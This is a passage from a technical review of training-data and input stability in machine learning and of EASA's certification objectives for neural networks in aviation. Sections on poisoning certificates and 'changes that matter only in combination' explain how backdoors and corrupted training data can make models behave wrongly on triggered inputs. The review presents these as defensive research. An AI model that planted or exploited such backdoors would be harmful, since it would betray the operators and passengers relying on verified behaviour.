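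For much larger models, voting is still the practical option. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) extends it to models that write text. One type of certificate gives the number of training examples an attacker would have to corrupt to change any token (a word or part of a word) in the output, and a second gives the number needed to produce a particular harmful output. The second type held in over 90% of cases with nine corrupted examples and outputs of more than 20 tokens. The method also certified an AI agent's choice of software tools with 0.5% of the training data corrupted. It adds little computation to training but a great deal to running the model.

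### Tolerated errors and actual errors

If a training set has at most r labelling errors, a certificate of radius r guarantees that training on the corrected labels would have given the same prediction. Northcutt and colleagues found an error rate of 0.15% in the test set for handwritten digits. The same rate in the training set would mean 90 wrong labels, far fewer than the median radius of 645. But their average over ten data sets was at least 3.3%, which would mean at least 1,650 wrong labels in a training set the size of CIFAR-10's. That exceeds the median radius for CIFAR-10, which is 392, or 9 if the images may change too. Certificates are harder still to apply to driving data, because many of the errors there are missing boxes rather than wrong classes.

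A prediction may survive more than r errors, because the certificates allow for the worst choice of errors. In Meyer and colleagues' income data, only 12% of predictions are certain to survive whichever 3% of the labels are wrong, but far more would probably survive if the wrong labels were chosen at random. Retraining with random errors is therefore the better way to estimate the effect of ordinary mistakes, and certificates are most useful against a small number of errors from sabotage or a common cause.

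The vote can tolerate 100 wrong labels in a million, as in the earlier example, if the winning class leads by at least 200 votes. If engineers trained 500 models on 2,000 labels each, a vote of 350 to 150 would be enough. The component would then have to run 500 models on every input, and the task would have to be learnable from 2,000 labels, perhaps using features learned from unlabelled data.

Clean accuracy can fall sharply. DPA reaches 70% on CIFAR-10, while the single network that Zhang and colleagues trained on all the correct labels reached 85.75%. An applicant using DPA would accept many more errors on ordinary inputs in return for protection against nine changed training points.

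Like the proofs about input changes, each of these certificates covers a single input and doesn't show that the prediction is correct. Voting methods produce votes with every prediction, so the system can calculate a certified radius for each new input during operation and flag a narrow lead. Antidote would have to run a new proof for each input, which took minutes for some of the digits.

Many of the better results also rely on part of the training data being uncorrupted. SS-DPA assumes that the images are unaltered, and the fine-tuning experiments assume that the pretrained network was trained on clean data. If 500 voting models all start from the same pretrained network, a corrupted point in that network's training data could change all 500 votes.

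## Whether one kind of stability implies the other

Two deliberately extreme learning algorithms show that neither kind of stability guarantees the other. An applicant with strong evidence that a model is stable under changes to the training data therefore can't assume that it is also stable under noisy inputs, or vice versa.

### Two counterexamples

Suppose a learning algorithm ignores its training set and always returns

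f(x) = sin(1000πx).

Changing, relabelling or deleting training points has no effect on f, so its uniform stability constant γ, which bounds how much replacing one training point can change the loss on any example, is 0. But f(2.0005) = 1 and f(2.0015) = −1, so a sensor error of 0.001 can move the output across its whole range. The Lipschitz constant of f is 1000π, or about 3,142.

A parity algorithm has the opposite problem. It counts the training images labelled "runway" and produces a model that predicts "runway" for every input if the count is odd and "no runway" if it is even. Either model is constant, so its Lipschitz constant is 0 and every prediction is locally robust (unchanged by nearby inputs) at any radius. But if 501 of 1,000 images should be labelled "runway" and an annotator mislabels one of them, the count drops to 500 and every prediction reverses. If each label has a 1%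 chance of being wrong, the number of errors is odd about half the time, so about half of all retrained models would reverse every prediction.

Neither algorithm is practical, but useful algorithms can have the same weaknesses. For example, a least-squares algorithm could add a fixed ripple to the line it fits, so that f(x) = wx + 0.2 sin(1000πx). Changes to the training data would affect the slope w exactly as before, and the output would stay within 0.2 of the line. But a sensor error of 0.001 could change the output by about 0.4, twice the tolerance of 0.2 in the earlier example.

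In the other direction, recording 7.8 as 0.78 in the four-point example lowers the slope from 1.99 to 1.054. A sensor error of 0.1 then moves the output by 0.105 instead of 0.199. On a test of model stability alone, the model fitted to the recording error would score better than the correct one.

The parity algorithm also shows that a small generalisation gap does not prove that a learning algorithm is stable. It can return only two models. With 10,000 independent training examples, both models' training errors are within 0.017 of their true errors with 99% confidence, even though γ has its largest possible value.

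### Penalties and input noise

In linear models, a penalty on steep slopes reduces sensitivity to changes in both the training data and the inputs. In the four-point example, a ridge penalty of K = 30 halved the slope and the effect of a wrong label on the slope. The effect of a sensor error on the prediction is proportional to the slope, so it halved too.

Adding random noise to the training inputs has a similar effect. If the noise is fresh at each step and has variance η², the average loss of a line on one point is

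(y − wx)² + η²w².

Over n points the extra part adds up to nη²w², which is a ridge penalty with K = nη². For four points and noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, K is 1 and the slope falls to 59.7/31 = 1.93. In the earlier example, accidental noise of the same size in the recorded inputs gave the same slope.

Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, extends the result to neural networks. For small noise and one input, the average squared error is approximately

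(f(x) − y)² + η²[f′(x)² + (f(x) − y)f″(x)],

where f′ is the slope of f and f″ its curvature. The curvature term is awkward because it can be negative. Bishop shows that it vanishes at the minimum, to this order of approximation. The best f(x) is the average of the labels at x, so the differences f(x) − y cancel out. That leaves a penalty on the squared slope. The argument assumes a very large data set and a network flexible enough to reach that average.

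Developers can therefore minimise the penalty directly instead of adding noise. They can also correct a finished model using the matrix of second derivatives from influence functions. In the four-point example, this correction gives a slope of 1.924, compared with 1.926 from retraining.

The penalty applies to the average slope over the training inputs, so a network can still be steep near a rare training input. It also does not give deep networks a useful γ, because the proof for ridge regression requires a convex loss and a penalty on the parameters themselves.

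### Algorithmic robustness

Xu and Mannor, in *Robustness and Generalization* (2010), derive a bound on the generalisation gap from how a model treats similar examples. They divide all possible examples into K sets before seeing any data. An algorithm is robust in their sense if the trained model's loss on a training example differs by at most ε from its loss on any other example in the same set. The gap is then of the order of

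ε + √(K/n).

The ε term accounts for differences within a set, and the square-root term accounts for the chance that training examples fall into the sets in different proportions from new examples.

The number of sets grows quickly with the number of inputs. With two classes and two inputs, each cut into ten slices, K is 200, and 10,000 training examples give a square root of 0.14. With six inputs, K is two million and the square root is 14, which is useless for a loss between 0 and 1. *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds* (2022) gives an improved bound that depends on the data actually collected.

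Despite its name, algorithmic robustness concerns the losses on two close examples, not a comparison of two training sets. *Supervised Metric Learning with Generalization Guarantees* (2013) distinguishes it from uniform stability, which concerns the loss on one example when the training set changes. The parity algorithm is perfectly robust in this sense. If the possible examples are divided into those labelled "runway" and the rest, a constant model has the same loss on every example in each group, so K = 2 and ε = 0. An applicant therefore could not use algorithmic robustness as evidence that a learning algorithm is stable.

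*Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization* (2024) points out that a small gap does not imply robustness in this sense either. The sine function, for example, does equally well on training and new data on average because it does not depend on the training data, but its loss can change completely between two very close inputs. However, Xu and Mannor prove that a weaker form of their property is necessary and sufficient for generalisation as the amount of data grows without limit.

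### Memorised labels

A learning algorithm that memorises wrong training labels can produce a model that is unstable to changes in its inputs. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues, 2020) proves this for data that fall into clusters.

Suppose images form 100 equally common clusters of radius ρ, each containing only one class, and annotators mislabel a random 1% of images. With about 92,100 training images, there is a 99% chance that every cluster contains at least one mislabelled image. A classifier that fits the training set perfectly misclassifies that image, which is within 2ρ of every other image in the cluster. An attacker who can change inputs by up to 2ρ could therefore make every prediction wrong.

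Ordinary tests might not reveal this, because a classifier that is wrong only at the roughly 920 mislabelled images would still be right on practically every new image. The theorem holds for any classifier with no training errors, whatever its structure. How much the theorem matters depends on ρ, because a change of 2ρ could be unrealistically large if the clusters are wide.

In Sanyal and colleagues' experiments, networks that fitted noisy labels perfectly became more vulnerable to attack as the share of wrong labels rose. But removing the wrong labels alone did not make the networks robust, so memorisation is only one cause of the vulnerability.

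Experiments in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022) suggest that real labelling errors harm robustness less than uniformly random ones. One likely reason is that people mostly mislabel difficult images, which leaves many clusters without errors. Accuracy on ordinary inputs, however, usually suffers more from errors with a pattern than from random ones.

### Adversarial training

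Adversarial training is a common way to make a model more stable under input changes. At each step, it looks for the perturbation of size at most ε that increases the loss most, then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on the perturbed input. Several analyses find that this can make the learning algorithm less stable under changes to the training data.

The difficulty comes from kinks in the loss. For a line through the origin, the worst perturbation moves the prediction away from the label, so the loss on a point becomes

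(|y − wx| + ε|w|)².

For the point (3, 6.2), this loss has a kink at w = 2.067, where the line passes through the point and the direction of the worst-case input change switches. If two training runs have slopes of 2.06 and 2.07 and ε is 0.1, one step of size 0.02 on this point moves the slopes to 2.086 and 2.043, so the distance between them grows from 0.010 to 0.043. An ordinary training step would move them closer together, to 2.062 and 2.069.

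Hardt and colleagues' bound for convex losses relies on two runs never moving further apart when they take a step on the same example. In *On the Algorithmic Stability of Adversarial Training*, Xing, Song and Cheng show that without this guarantee, the distance between two runs with a constant step size α can grow in proportion to α√T + αT/n, where T is the number of steps and n is the number of training examples. In ordinary training on a smooth convex loss, the distance can grow only in proportion to αT/n, which shrinks with more data. Xing and colleagues also construct a case in which the distance grows as fast as the larger expression allows once T reaches n.

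Keeping both parts small would take about n² steps of size 1/n^1.5. For 10,000 training points, that is 10,000 passes through the data with a step size of 0.000001, which Xing and colleagues consider impractical. They suggest adding a little noise to the parameters and inputs during training so that it avoids the kinks. In a simulated regression with ten inputs, the noise reduced a measure of how abruptly the gradient changes, lowering its 99.9th percentile from 323 to 234.

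Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, make the bound depend on the size of the perturbation. For convex losses they obtain

average gap ≤ (2G²/n + 2G·L_z·ε)(α₁ + α₂ + … + α_T).

As before, G is the steepest slope of the loss with respect to the parameters. L_z limits how fast the gradient changes when the input changes. Without the extra term 2G·L_z·ε, this is the ordinary bound. That bound came to 0.02 for G = 1, a step size of 0.001 and ten passes. If L_z is also 1 and there are 10,000 training points, a perturbation of ε = 8/255, a common choice for images, adds 6.3 to the bound. More data would not reduce this extra part, and more training steps would increase it.

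Xiao and colleagues offer this as an explanation of robust overfitting, in which accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising during adversarial training, but accuracy on attacked test images starts to fall after a certain point. They observed robust overfitting on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. With a fixed step size, test accuracy under attack fell faster for larger perturbations, as the bound suggests. The bound is also lower when training stops early or the parameters are averaged over the run, and both remedies help in practice.

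The timing of the overfitting fits the bound less well. In the experiments with a varying step size, overfitting began around epoch 100, just when the step size dropped from 0.1 to 0.01. From then on, the sum of the step sizes grows only a tenth as fast, and so does the bound. The bound also does not predict the size of the gap, because its value is 6.3 and the loss lies between 0 and 1.

*Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a newer training method that removes the extra term under certain assumptions. The method keeps a second, slowly updated copy of the parameters and penalises the distance between the two copies. A strong enough penalty makes the objective in each round of training convex, even though the original loss is not. An ordinary ridge penalty of that strength would distort the solution, because it pulls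 the parameters towards zero instead of towards their recent values.

In these experiments, the method largely prevented the late drop in test accuracy. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy under a standard set of four attacks. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that also penalises differences between the outputs for clean and perturbed inputs.

| Training method | Adversarial loss | TRADES loss |
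|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient descent | 50.8% | 51.9% |
| New method | 51.7% | 55.2% |
| Ordinary gradient descent, more data | 58.4% | 59.5% |
| New method, more data | 59.1% | 62.8% |

More data helped much more than the new method, which suggests that the extra term explains only a small part of the remaining error. Averaging the parameters gave similar accuracy to the new method, but it has no proof of stability. The new method's proof assumes that adding a fixed quadratic term makes the loss convex, which may not be true for deep networks.

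Tian and Mao (2025), in *Algorithmic Stability Based Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Training*, dispute the earlier explanations, arguing that Xing and colleagues' bound does not reflect the observed difference between adversarial and ordinary training, and that the 2022 bound does not vanish with more data. They attribute much of the problem to the attack used in training, projected gradient descent. It usually uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient, so a tiny change in the parameters can reverse a pixel's perturbation.

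To test this, Tian and Mao replaced the sign with a smoother function. Smoother functions produced a smaller gap between training and test error, and a sufficiently smooth one eliminated robust overfitting. But the resulting networks remained vulnerable to the usual sign-based attack, even on their own training images, so narrowing the gap sacrificed the protection that adversarial training is meant to provide.

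Tian and Mao's own bound has a weakness too. It can shrink as 1/n for a fixed number of steps, but for non-convex losses it contains a factor that at least doubles with every step and exceeds 10³⁰ after 100 steps. They acknowledge that an upper bound may not be enough to explain poor generalisation.

The effect probably also depends on the training method. According to *Stability and Generalization in Free Adversarial Training* (2024), updating the perturbations and the parameters together may give a smaller gap than fully optimising each perturbation first. *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training* (2025) analyses decentralised training with convex losses and again finds a bound that grows with the perturbation size and the number of steps.

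This does not prove that adversarial training makes every network more sensitive to its training data. Sanyal and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks did not learn some wrong labels, which should make them less sensitive to those labels. The networks also failed to learn some unusual images with correct labels. An applicant who adopts adversarial training to pass a model stability test should therefore repeat the retraining experiments and compare the churn with that of ordinary training.

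### Changes that matter only in combination

Some changes to training data have no visible effect until a particular kind of input appears. Suppose the four-point example has a second input m, which is 1 if a certain mark is visible in the image and 0 otherwise, so the model is now wx + vm. None of the four training points has the mark, so training that starts from v = 0 leaves v at 0.

Now add one wrong training point with x = 3, m = 1 and label 0. Least squares can fit this point exactly by setting v to −3w, without any effect on the other four. The slope stays at 1.99 and v becomes −5.97. The outputs at x = 3 are:

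| | Original training set | With the extra point |
|---|---|---|
| Input without the mark | 5.97 | 5.97 |
| Input with the mark | 5.97 | 0 |

Separate tests can easily miss this problem. If engineers retrain with and without the extra point and compare the models on unmarked inputs, they find no difference. If they then change the new model's inputs slightly, for example by changing m by 0.01, the output changes by only 0.06. Testing the original model on marked inputs also reveals nothing. Testing the new model with m = 1 would expose the problem, but the engineers would have to know which mark to look for.

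This can happen by accident, for instance if a lens reflection appears only in training images labelled "no runway". In a backdoor attack, someone does it deliberately by changing some training data so that the model behaves normally unless an input contains a chosen pattern.

A joint guarantee covers both changes at once. In the notation used for training-data certificates, it requires

A(S′)(x′) = A(S)(x)

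for every permitted combination of a changed training set S′ and a changed input x′. *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) does this by treating training and prediction as a single function of the training inputs, the labels and the new input. It adds random noise to all three, trains many classifiers on the noisy data and takes a vote. The vote stays the same as long as the total number of changed values, in training and operation together, is within a certified limit.

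*RAB* (2020) develops a more general framework of this kind. It also trains a classifier on each of many noisy training sets, and provides guarantees for different models and types of noise.

The shared limit is easy to exceed. Marking nine pixels on one training image, giving that image a wrong label and putting the same mark on a new input changes 19 values. Each further training image with the mark and a wrong label adds ten, so 100 such images would require a limit of at least 1,009. The first of these methods was tested on telling the digits 1 and 7 apart, one of the easiest image tasks.

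## What aviation authorities require

EASA asks applicants for less evidence on the stability of the learning algorithm than on the stability of the trained model. An applicant should "provide an analysis" of the algorithm's stability, but should "perform and document the verification" of the model's. In aviation, verification means checking a product against requirements fixed beforehand.

Both phrases come from Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper, published in March 2024. The paper consists largely of numbered objectives. Most come with an "anticipated" means of compliance, EASA's current idea of how an applicant could meet them. The codes LM and IMP stand for learning management and implementation, and the suffix SL marks an objective that applies only to supervised learning. These objectives bear most directly on stability:

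| Subject | Learning algorithm and trained model | Inference model |
|---|---|---|
| Metrics and acceptable levels | LM-02: capture the requirements | IMP-01: capture the requirements, including the permitted difference from the trained model |
| Performance on unseen data | LM-04: provide bounds; LM-14: verify them | No counterpart |
| Bias, variance, reproducibility | LM-07-SL: provide evidence; LM-08: meet the required levels | No counterpart |
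| Changes in training | LM-11: provide an analysis | No counterpart |
| Small changes to inputs | LM-12: perform and document the verification | IMP-09: the same |
| Adverse conditions | LM-13: perform and document the verification | IMP-10: the same |
| Conversion and optimisation | LM-06: document and assess the impact | IMP-06: verify that the model's properties survive |

EASA sets no numerical threshold for any of them.

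### Levels the applicant chooses

Under LM-02, applicants choose their own metrics for stability and robustness, decide what levels are acceptable, and record both in their planning documents. EASA accepts that the levels will depend on the use case. Its main constraint is that the perturbations in a stability test should be representative of the ODD.

Under that constraint, the runway proofs by Cohen and colleagues could only supplement tests, because they covered noise of at most a fifth of a grey level. When a camera takes two pictures of the same scene, a pixel whose brightness lies between two grey levels can easily be recorded as one level in the first picture and the other in the second, a change five times as large as the proofs cover. An applicant with a similar detector would have to measure the real camera's noise and test at that level.

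Under LM-02, an applicant specifies acceptable levels of model stability, model robustness, bias and variance. LM-02 does not explicitly list the stability of the learning algorithm, so an applicant can do the analysis for LM-11 without first setting a pass mark. The required level of variance is the closest thing to a pass mark. An applicant can still set a stricter target, for example that wrong labels on 1% of the training points should add no more than one percentage point of churn in any part of the ODD.

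### Generalisation bounds

For LM-04, EASA wants a quantified limit on the gap between a model's performance in development and its performance in operation. Its example is a bound based on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points that a family of models can label in every possible way. With VC dimension d, n training points and a permitted failure probability δ, the gap stays below

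√((d ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ))/n).

With 10,000 training points and δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.09 for d = 10 and 0.55 for d = 1,000. A model family with a VC dimension of one million would need about 3.5 billion training points for a bound of 0.05. About 920 independent test examples give the same margin with the same confidence, which is why EASA currently points applicants with large models to the test set.

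This creates a difficulty with LM-14, under which the applicant verifies the bound using the test set. If the bound came from the same test examples, the check can't fail. A meaningful check needs examples that weren't used to derive the bound, so the applicant has to collect more test data or split the existing data in two.

### Variance and reproducibility

LM-07-SL concerns the choice of model family. A family that is too simple misses real patterns (high bias), and one that is too flexible gives a different model for every data set (high variance). EASA wants applicants to estimate bias and variance on validation data and to provide evidence that training is reproducible.

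Training is reproducible in a weak sense if it returns exactly the same weights when run with the same data and seed on deterministic hardware. Even the parity algorithm from the earlier counterexample is reproducible in this sense, although a single wrong label reverses all of its predictions. EASA seems to require more, because it links reproducibility to low variance. An applicant should therefore do more than rerun an archived script, and show that training gives similar models when the seed and the sample of data change.

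The anticipated means of compliance for LM-08 is weaker evidence of stability than the validation estimates for LM-07-SL because, taken literally, it measures error only on the training data. For the selected model, EASA defines bias as the mean of the training error and variance as the statistical variance of the training error, so a model can score well on both by memorising its training data. The network that learned random labels in Zhang and colleagues' experiment made no training errors. If every retraining gives the same result, its bias and variance are both zero, the best possible values, even though it does no better than chance on new images.

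### Analysis for the algorithm, verification for the model

The anticipated means of compliance for LM-11 lists possible sources of instability, such as wrong labels and the tuning of settings, and says that managing their effects will help to demonstrate stability and repeatability. It does not say how to measure these effects or how small they should be. The analysis could include a retraining experiment, a proven γ or a set of certificates. As worded, the objective only requires an analysis, so a report that the algorithm is unstable could also form part of it.

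An applicant cannot satisfy LM-12 in that way, because LM-02 requires acceptable levels for model stability. The verification must cover the whole ODD, including ordinary conditions, singular points, and edge and corner cases. A closing objective, LM-16, requires the applicant to confirm that the stability checks covered the ODD.

For performance, LM-16 has a weaker coverage criterion, that the evaluation should cover all pairs of ODD parameters. Suppose there are six parameters, such as altitude and time of day, each divided into five ranges. This gives 375 pairs of ranges but 15,625 complete combinations. A set of 25 well-chosen test cases can cover all the pairs, but it could easily include rain at dusk, rain with a crosswind and a crosswind at dusk without including all three together.

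Objective LM-13 also covers inputs from outside the expected distribution and "adversarial" test cases, which EASA defines broadly as cases that don't follow from the requirements but may affect the component's behaviour. EASA considers formal methods promising for this objective, though for now they are limited to local evaluations. It suggests using them to find adversarial inputs, then adding those inputs to the data set and retraining the model.

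That remedy can weaken the evidence for other objectives. Retraining produces a new model, so the applicant has to repeat the verification for LM-12. Because the remedy resembles adversarial training, the applicant would be wise to repeat the analysis for LM-11 as well.

### The model on the target hardware

Most of the objectives for the inference model repeat those for the trained model. IMP-09, on stability, has the same anticipated means of compliance as LM-12, almost word for word. An applicant who has verified the trained model must therefore show stability again after conversion.

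Formal methods may matter more at this stage than before it. EASA expects IMP-06, the objective on preserving the model's properties, to require specific methods such as formal verification. The applicant lists the properties that should be preserved, then checks them within the tolerances from IMP-01. A bound on the difference between the two models, like those Debbas and colleagues computed, would be suitable evidence if it were tight enough.

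For the software and hardware that run the model, EASA largely relies on its existing guidance for avionics. It covers several kinds of chip but not the peculiarities of graphics processors and other AI accelerators, such as processing steps whose timing or order can vary. EASA says these will need their own guidance.

IMP-07 requires the applicant to analyze the differences between the training platform and the platform used for verification, unless the applicant verifies all the model's properties on the target platform (the final hardware).

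### How critical the component may be

Aviation authorities assign each piece of software or hardware an assurance level based on how serious its failure would be. For aircraft items, the levels run from A, the strictest, to D. The level determines whether the applicant should satisfy an EASA objective with independence (someone other than the developer does the checking), should satisfy it without independence, or may choose whether to satisfy it.

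At first, EASA will accept only applications whose machine learning components contain no level A or B items, because experience with the guidance is limited and some of the most challenging objectives still lack means of compliance at the highest levels. Designers often lower an item's level when another item can catch its failures, but EASA does not allow this inside a machine learning component for now. A company therefore can't yet use this guidance to put a neural network in a function whose failure could directly cause a crash, however good its stability evidence is.

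The limit is tighter for unsupervised learning, in which the training data have no labels. EASA initially restricts it to the lowest assurance level, partly because LM-04 and LM-14 may be harder to satisfy without labels.

### Guidance and binding requirements

The concept paper is guidance. EASA calls it a first set of usable objectives and states that following it does not guarantee approval. But EASA can refer to the paper in individual certification projects, and has already based a formal requirement on an earlier version, Issue 01. *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022) is a special condition, an extra requirement for products with features that the existing specifications don't adequately cover. In it, EASA asks applicants to show that they comply with each applicable objective in the technical chapter of Issue 01.

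EASA wrote the special condition after applicants in recent certification projects proposed embedding neural networks in their systems. It supplements two paragraphs of the specifications for small aeroplanes. The stated gap in those specifications concerned explainability and ethics, but the condition covers the whole chapter, including learning assurance. EASA did not consult on it separately because a ten-week consultation on the concept paper in 2021 had already covered the content.

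EASA has proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in response to the EU AI Act, along with acceptable means of compliance and guidance material. It published the proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech civil aviation authority's notice *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). The specifications are meant to support AI in the aviation domains named in the Act first, and to provide a framework for other domains later.

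In September 2026, AVweb reported that the comment period had closed in March, that EASA's responses were pending, and that a second proposal, with requirements for particular domains, was still to come. Applicants therefore can't yet rely on the proposed specifications as final rules.

Meanwhile, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper and accepted comments on it until 12 August. It extends the guidance to Level 3 applications, in which the human user may be remote or absent. Issue 02 covered only Level 1 (assistance to a human) and Level 2 (teams of humans and AI). EASA describes Issue 03 as the last concept paper planned under its current AI roadmap.

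| Document | Status in early October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Special condition for machine learning (April 2022) | Final; binding on projects to which EASA applies it |
| Concept paper, Issue 02 (March 2024) | Guidance |
| NPA 2025-07 (November 2025) | Proposed rules; comments closed |
| Concept paper, Issue 03 (June 2026) | Proposed guidance; comments closed |

### The joint industry standard

Aviation companies usually show compliance by following industry standards, but the established ones fit machine learning poorly. DO-178, the main standard for airborne software, assumes that engineers write requirements and then write code to meet them. According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), DO-178 and similar standards are insufficient for systems whose development starts from data.

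A joint committee of EUROCAE, which develops European aviation standards, and its American counterpart SAE International has been working on a replacement for these parts since 2019. The standard will be numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. EUROCAE opened a draft for comments in August 2025 (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). In slides from the same month, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication.

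The committee missed that date. EUROCAE's *WG-114* web page lists ED-324 as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. Supporting information, example use cases and an analysis of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning should follow by the end of June 2027.

The delay also affects EASA's guidance, because EASA intends to use this standard to help complete its means of compliance. Until it does, applicants have to agree with the agency on how many retrainings are enough for LM-11 and how much churn is allowed.

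### What MLEAP tried

EASA also expects research to fill some of the gaps. The MLEAP project ran from May 2022 to May 2024 with €1.475 million from the EU. Its partners were the French testing institute LNE, the consultancy Airbus Protect, and Numalis, a company that develops formal analysis tools and helps write the ISO/IEC standards on robustness. In slides for a conference on the results, EASA (2024) lists LM-02, LM-11, LM-12 and LM-13 as the main objectives of the project's work on algorithm and model robustness.

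The partners first tried out methods on small public data sets, such as handwritten digits, clothing images and recorded heartbeats. They then moved on to three aviation tasks:

| Task | Target | Conditions to cover |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribing air traffic control speech | No more than 10% of words wrong | Background noise, fast speech, French and Chinese accents |
| Finding lightning and dent damage in photographs of aircraft | 95% accuracy | Indoor and outdoor light, blur |
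| ACAS Xu collision avoidance for drones | Behaviour similar to the reference system, with a run every second | 45 regions of the input space, one for each network |

The speech recognition target shows why an acceptable error rate must specify the conditions it covers. In *MLEAP*, the project's executive summary, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues call for a word error rate of 10% regardless of noise, accent and speech rate. If a system has a 6% error rate on 80% of the recordings and 26% on the rest, which have unfamiliar accents, its average is exactly 10%. It would pass a test that checked only the average, despite missing the target for those accents.

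The speech data were also uneven. Airbus supplied 150 hours of recordings with French and Chinese accents, and four other collections supplied about 34 hours in total, with mostly European accents. An applicant who resamples such data at random would mainly measure the system's sensitivity to changes in the Airbus recordings. The applicant would have to perturb each group separately to learn about the other accents.

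Accuracy is a poor metric for detecting aircraft damage unless about half of the photographs show damage. If only 5% do, a model that never reports damage is 95% accurate. The slides therefore say to focus on true positives, the damage the model correctly finds. They also give two targets, about 90% in the list of requirements and over 95% in the description of the task. Under LM-02, an applicant would have to choose one before training.

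ACAS Xu is the easiest case for training stability because its networks are meant to reproduce existing lookup tables completely. Engineers know the intended answer at every point in the tables, so they can check each label automatically, and no annotator has to judge what an image shows. Any remaining label errors would be errors in the tables.

Galibert and colleagues reviewed more than 80 references and identified over fifteen factors that affect whether a data set is complete and representative. No method they tested could isolate even some of these factors, and all needed rigorous expert analysis. The experiments on speech data gave no helpful results. This is a problem for LM-12 as well as for data management, because an applicant can't show that stability tests cover the whole ODD without a way to recognise what is missing from the test data.

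According to the project's review of generalisation bounds, some measures based on the size of a network's weights correlated negatively with generalisation. An applicant who used them to choose between two models could therefore pick the worse one.

The project partners considered empirical, statistical and formal methods for robustness. They also distinguished five levels at which an image can change: pixel, domain, object, scene and scenario. For example, sensor noise changes pixels, and a truck parked beside the runway changes the scene. Since these levels may be linked to the definition of the ODD, they can be used to check that a test plan covers more than pixel noise.

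LM-11 is on the list of objectives, but the executive summary describes the robustness work mainly in terms of a model's inputs, such as corrupted or naturally noisy data. The concept paper has a similar emphasis. In it, EASA says it expects MLEAP to help refine the means of compliance for LM-04, LM-13, LM-14 and IMP-10, but does not say this under LM-11 or LM-12. The project's recommendations don't bind EASA. According to a disclaimer in the full final report, EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), the report expresses the opinion of the partners.

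### If only the frozen model flies

Under LM-02, applicants also confirm that the system cannot keep learning in operation, so the aircraft carries one fixed model. An objection to LM-11 is that, if that model has passed its verification, the other models the same algorithm might have produced from slightly different data seem irrelevant.

The objection can be right for components with few inputs, such as the ACAS Xu networks. If engineers prove that a property holds for every input in the ODD, it holds regardless of how they trained the network, and retraining experiments would add nothing to the proof.

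Engineers verify a camera-based model mostly by testing it on samples. Suppose the test set has only ten images of foggy approaches at dusk, and the model gets all ten right. A model with a 10% error rate in these conditions would get all ten right 35% of the time. Suppose the engineers then train several more models with different seeds and slightly perturbed data. On a large collection of unlabelled images from the same conditions, pairs of models disagree on 20% of the images on average. Whenever two models give different labels, at least one is wrong, so the models' average error rate on these images is at least 10%.

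The model on the aircraft may be better than average, but ten images are too few to show it. The engineers now know where they need more test data, without anyone having to label a new image. If the models had agreed, the engineers would have learned less, because the same wrong labels could have caused the same mistake in every model.

Tests of the frozen model also miss systematic labelling errors that the training and test sets share, such as runway outlines that are always too wide. Retraining with altered outlines on some of the images would show how closely the model follows such errors. The result is relevant to the model that flies because its weights already reflect any errors in its training data. Retraining doesn't reveal whether the original outlines are wrong, so someone still has to audit the labels.

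EASA's own reason for LM-11 is repeatability, which matters most during development. EASA warns that if engineers correct the data or the settings after verification, they may invalidate the test set and need a new one. An unstable algorithm makes such corrections risky, because the retrained model can match the old one's accuracy and still make new mistakes. For example, a correction meant to fix ten errors at dusk could replace them with errors in conditions the old model handled correctly.

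The same can happen after approval, for example if a company retrains a model for use at another airport. The new model needs its own verification whether or not the algorithm is stable. Evidence for LM-11 helps the company predict how much will change and how many attempts it may need, so at this stage it helps more with managing costs than with safety.

Generalisation bounds are a weak justification for requiring LM-11 under current practice. A bound computed from a fresh test set holds for the frozen model regardless of which algorithm produced it. The applicant needs evidence about the algorithm only if they derive the bound from uniform stability.

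LM-11 also applies to ready-made models. EASA wants the supplier's documentation to provide the evidence, but if the documentation is insufficient, the objective applies to the applicant. This holds even if the supplier delivers a finished inference model, for which EASA drops the separate verification of the trained model's stability but still requires verification of the inference model's stability. An applicant without access to the training data would have great difficulty producing the missing evidence, so it would be sensible to ask the supplier for the LM-11 analysis before buying.

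The objection does support a more flexible version of LM-11. Applicants who can prove the relevant properties across the whole ODD could reasonably do very little retraining. Those who rely on a few thousand test images should do much more, especially for conditions that are rare in the test set.

### Deliberate attacks

EASA describes the perturbations in LM-11 as fluctuations in the training set and deals with sabotage mainly through separate information security objectives. The applicant must identify security risks that affect safety, including threats specific to machine learning (IS-01), document an approach to reducing these risks (IS-02), and provide evidence that the protective measures work (IS-03).

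An analysis of accidental errors will rarely be enough to meet these objectives, because an attacker can choose the most harmful change. The applicant would also need to run a targeted search for such changes or provide a certificate that covers them.

A smaller gap is that EASA includes adversarial test cases in the anticipated means of compliance for LM-13, which covers the trained model, but not for IMP-10, the equivalent objective for the inference model on the target hardware. An attacker would attack the inference model, and rounding can change which inputs make a model fail. Applicants should therefore repeat the adversarial tests after conversion.

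The standards committee also treats security separately, in a planned EUROCAE report on information security concerns in developing AI-based systems. The report and ED-324 are both still drafts and have the same target date.

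## What rules outside aviation require

EASA is unusual in having a separate objective for the stability of the learning algorithm. Rules and standards in other fields typically require good training data and a robust model, but not a measurement of how much the model would change if the training data were slightly different. That measurement is hard to avoid for medical software in the United States, because manufacturers can get permission to keep retraining a product after approval.

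### The EU AI Act

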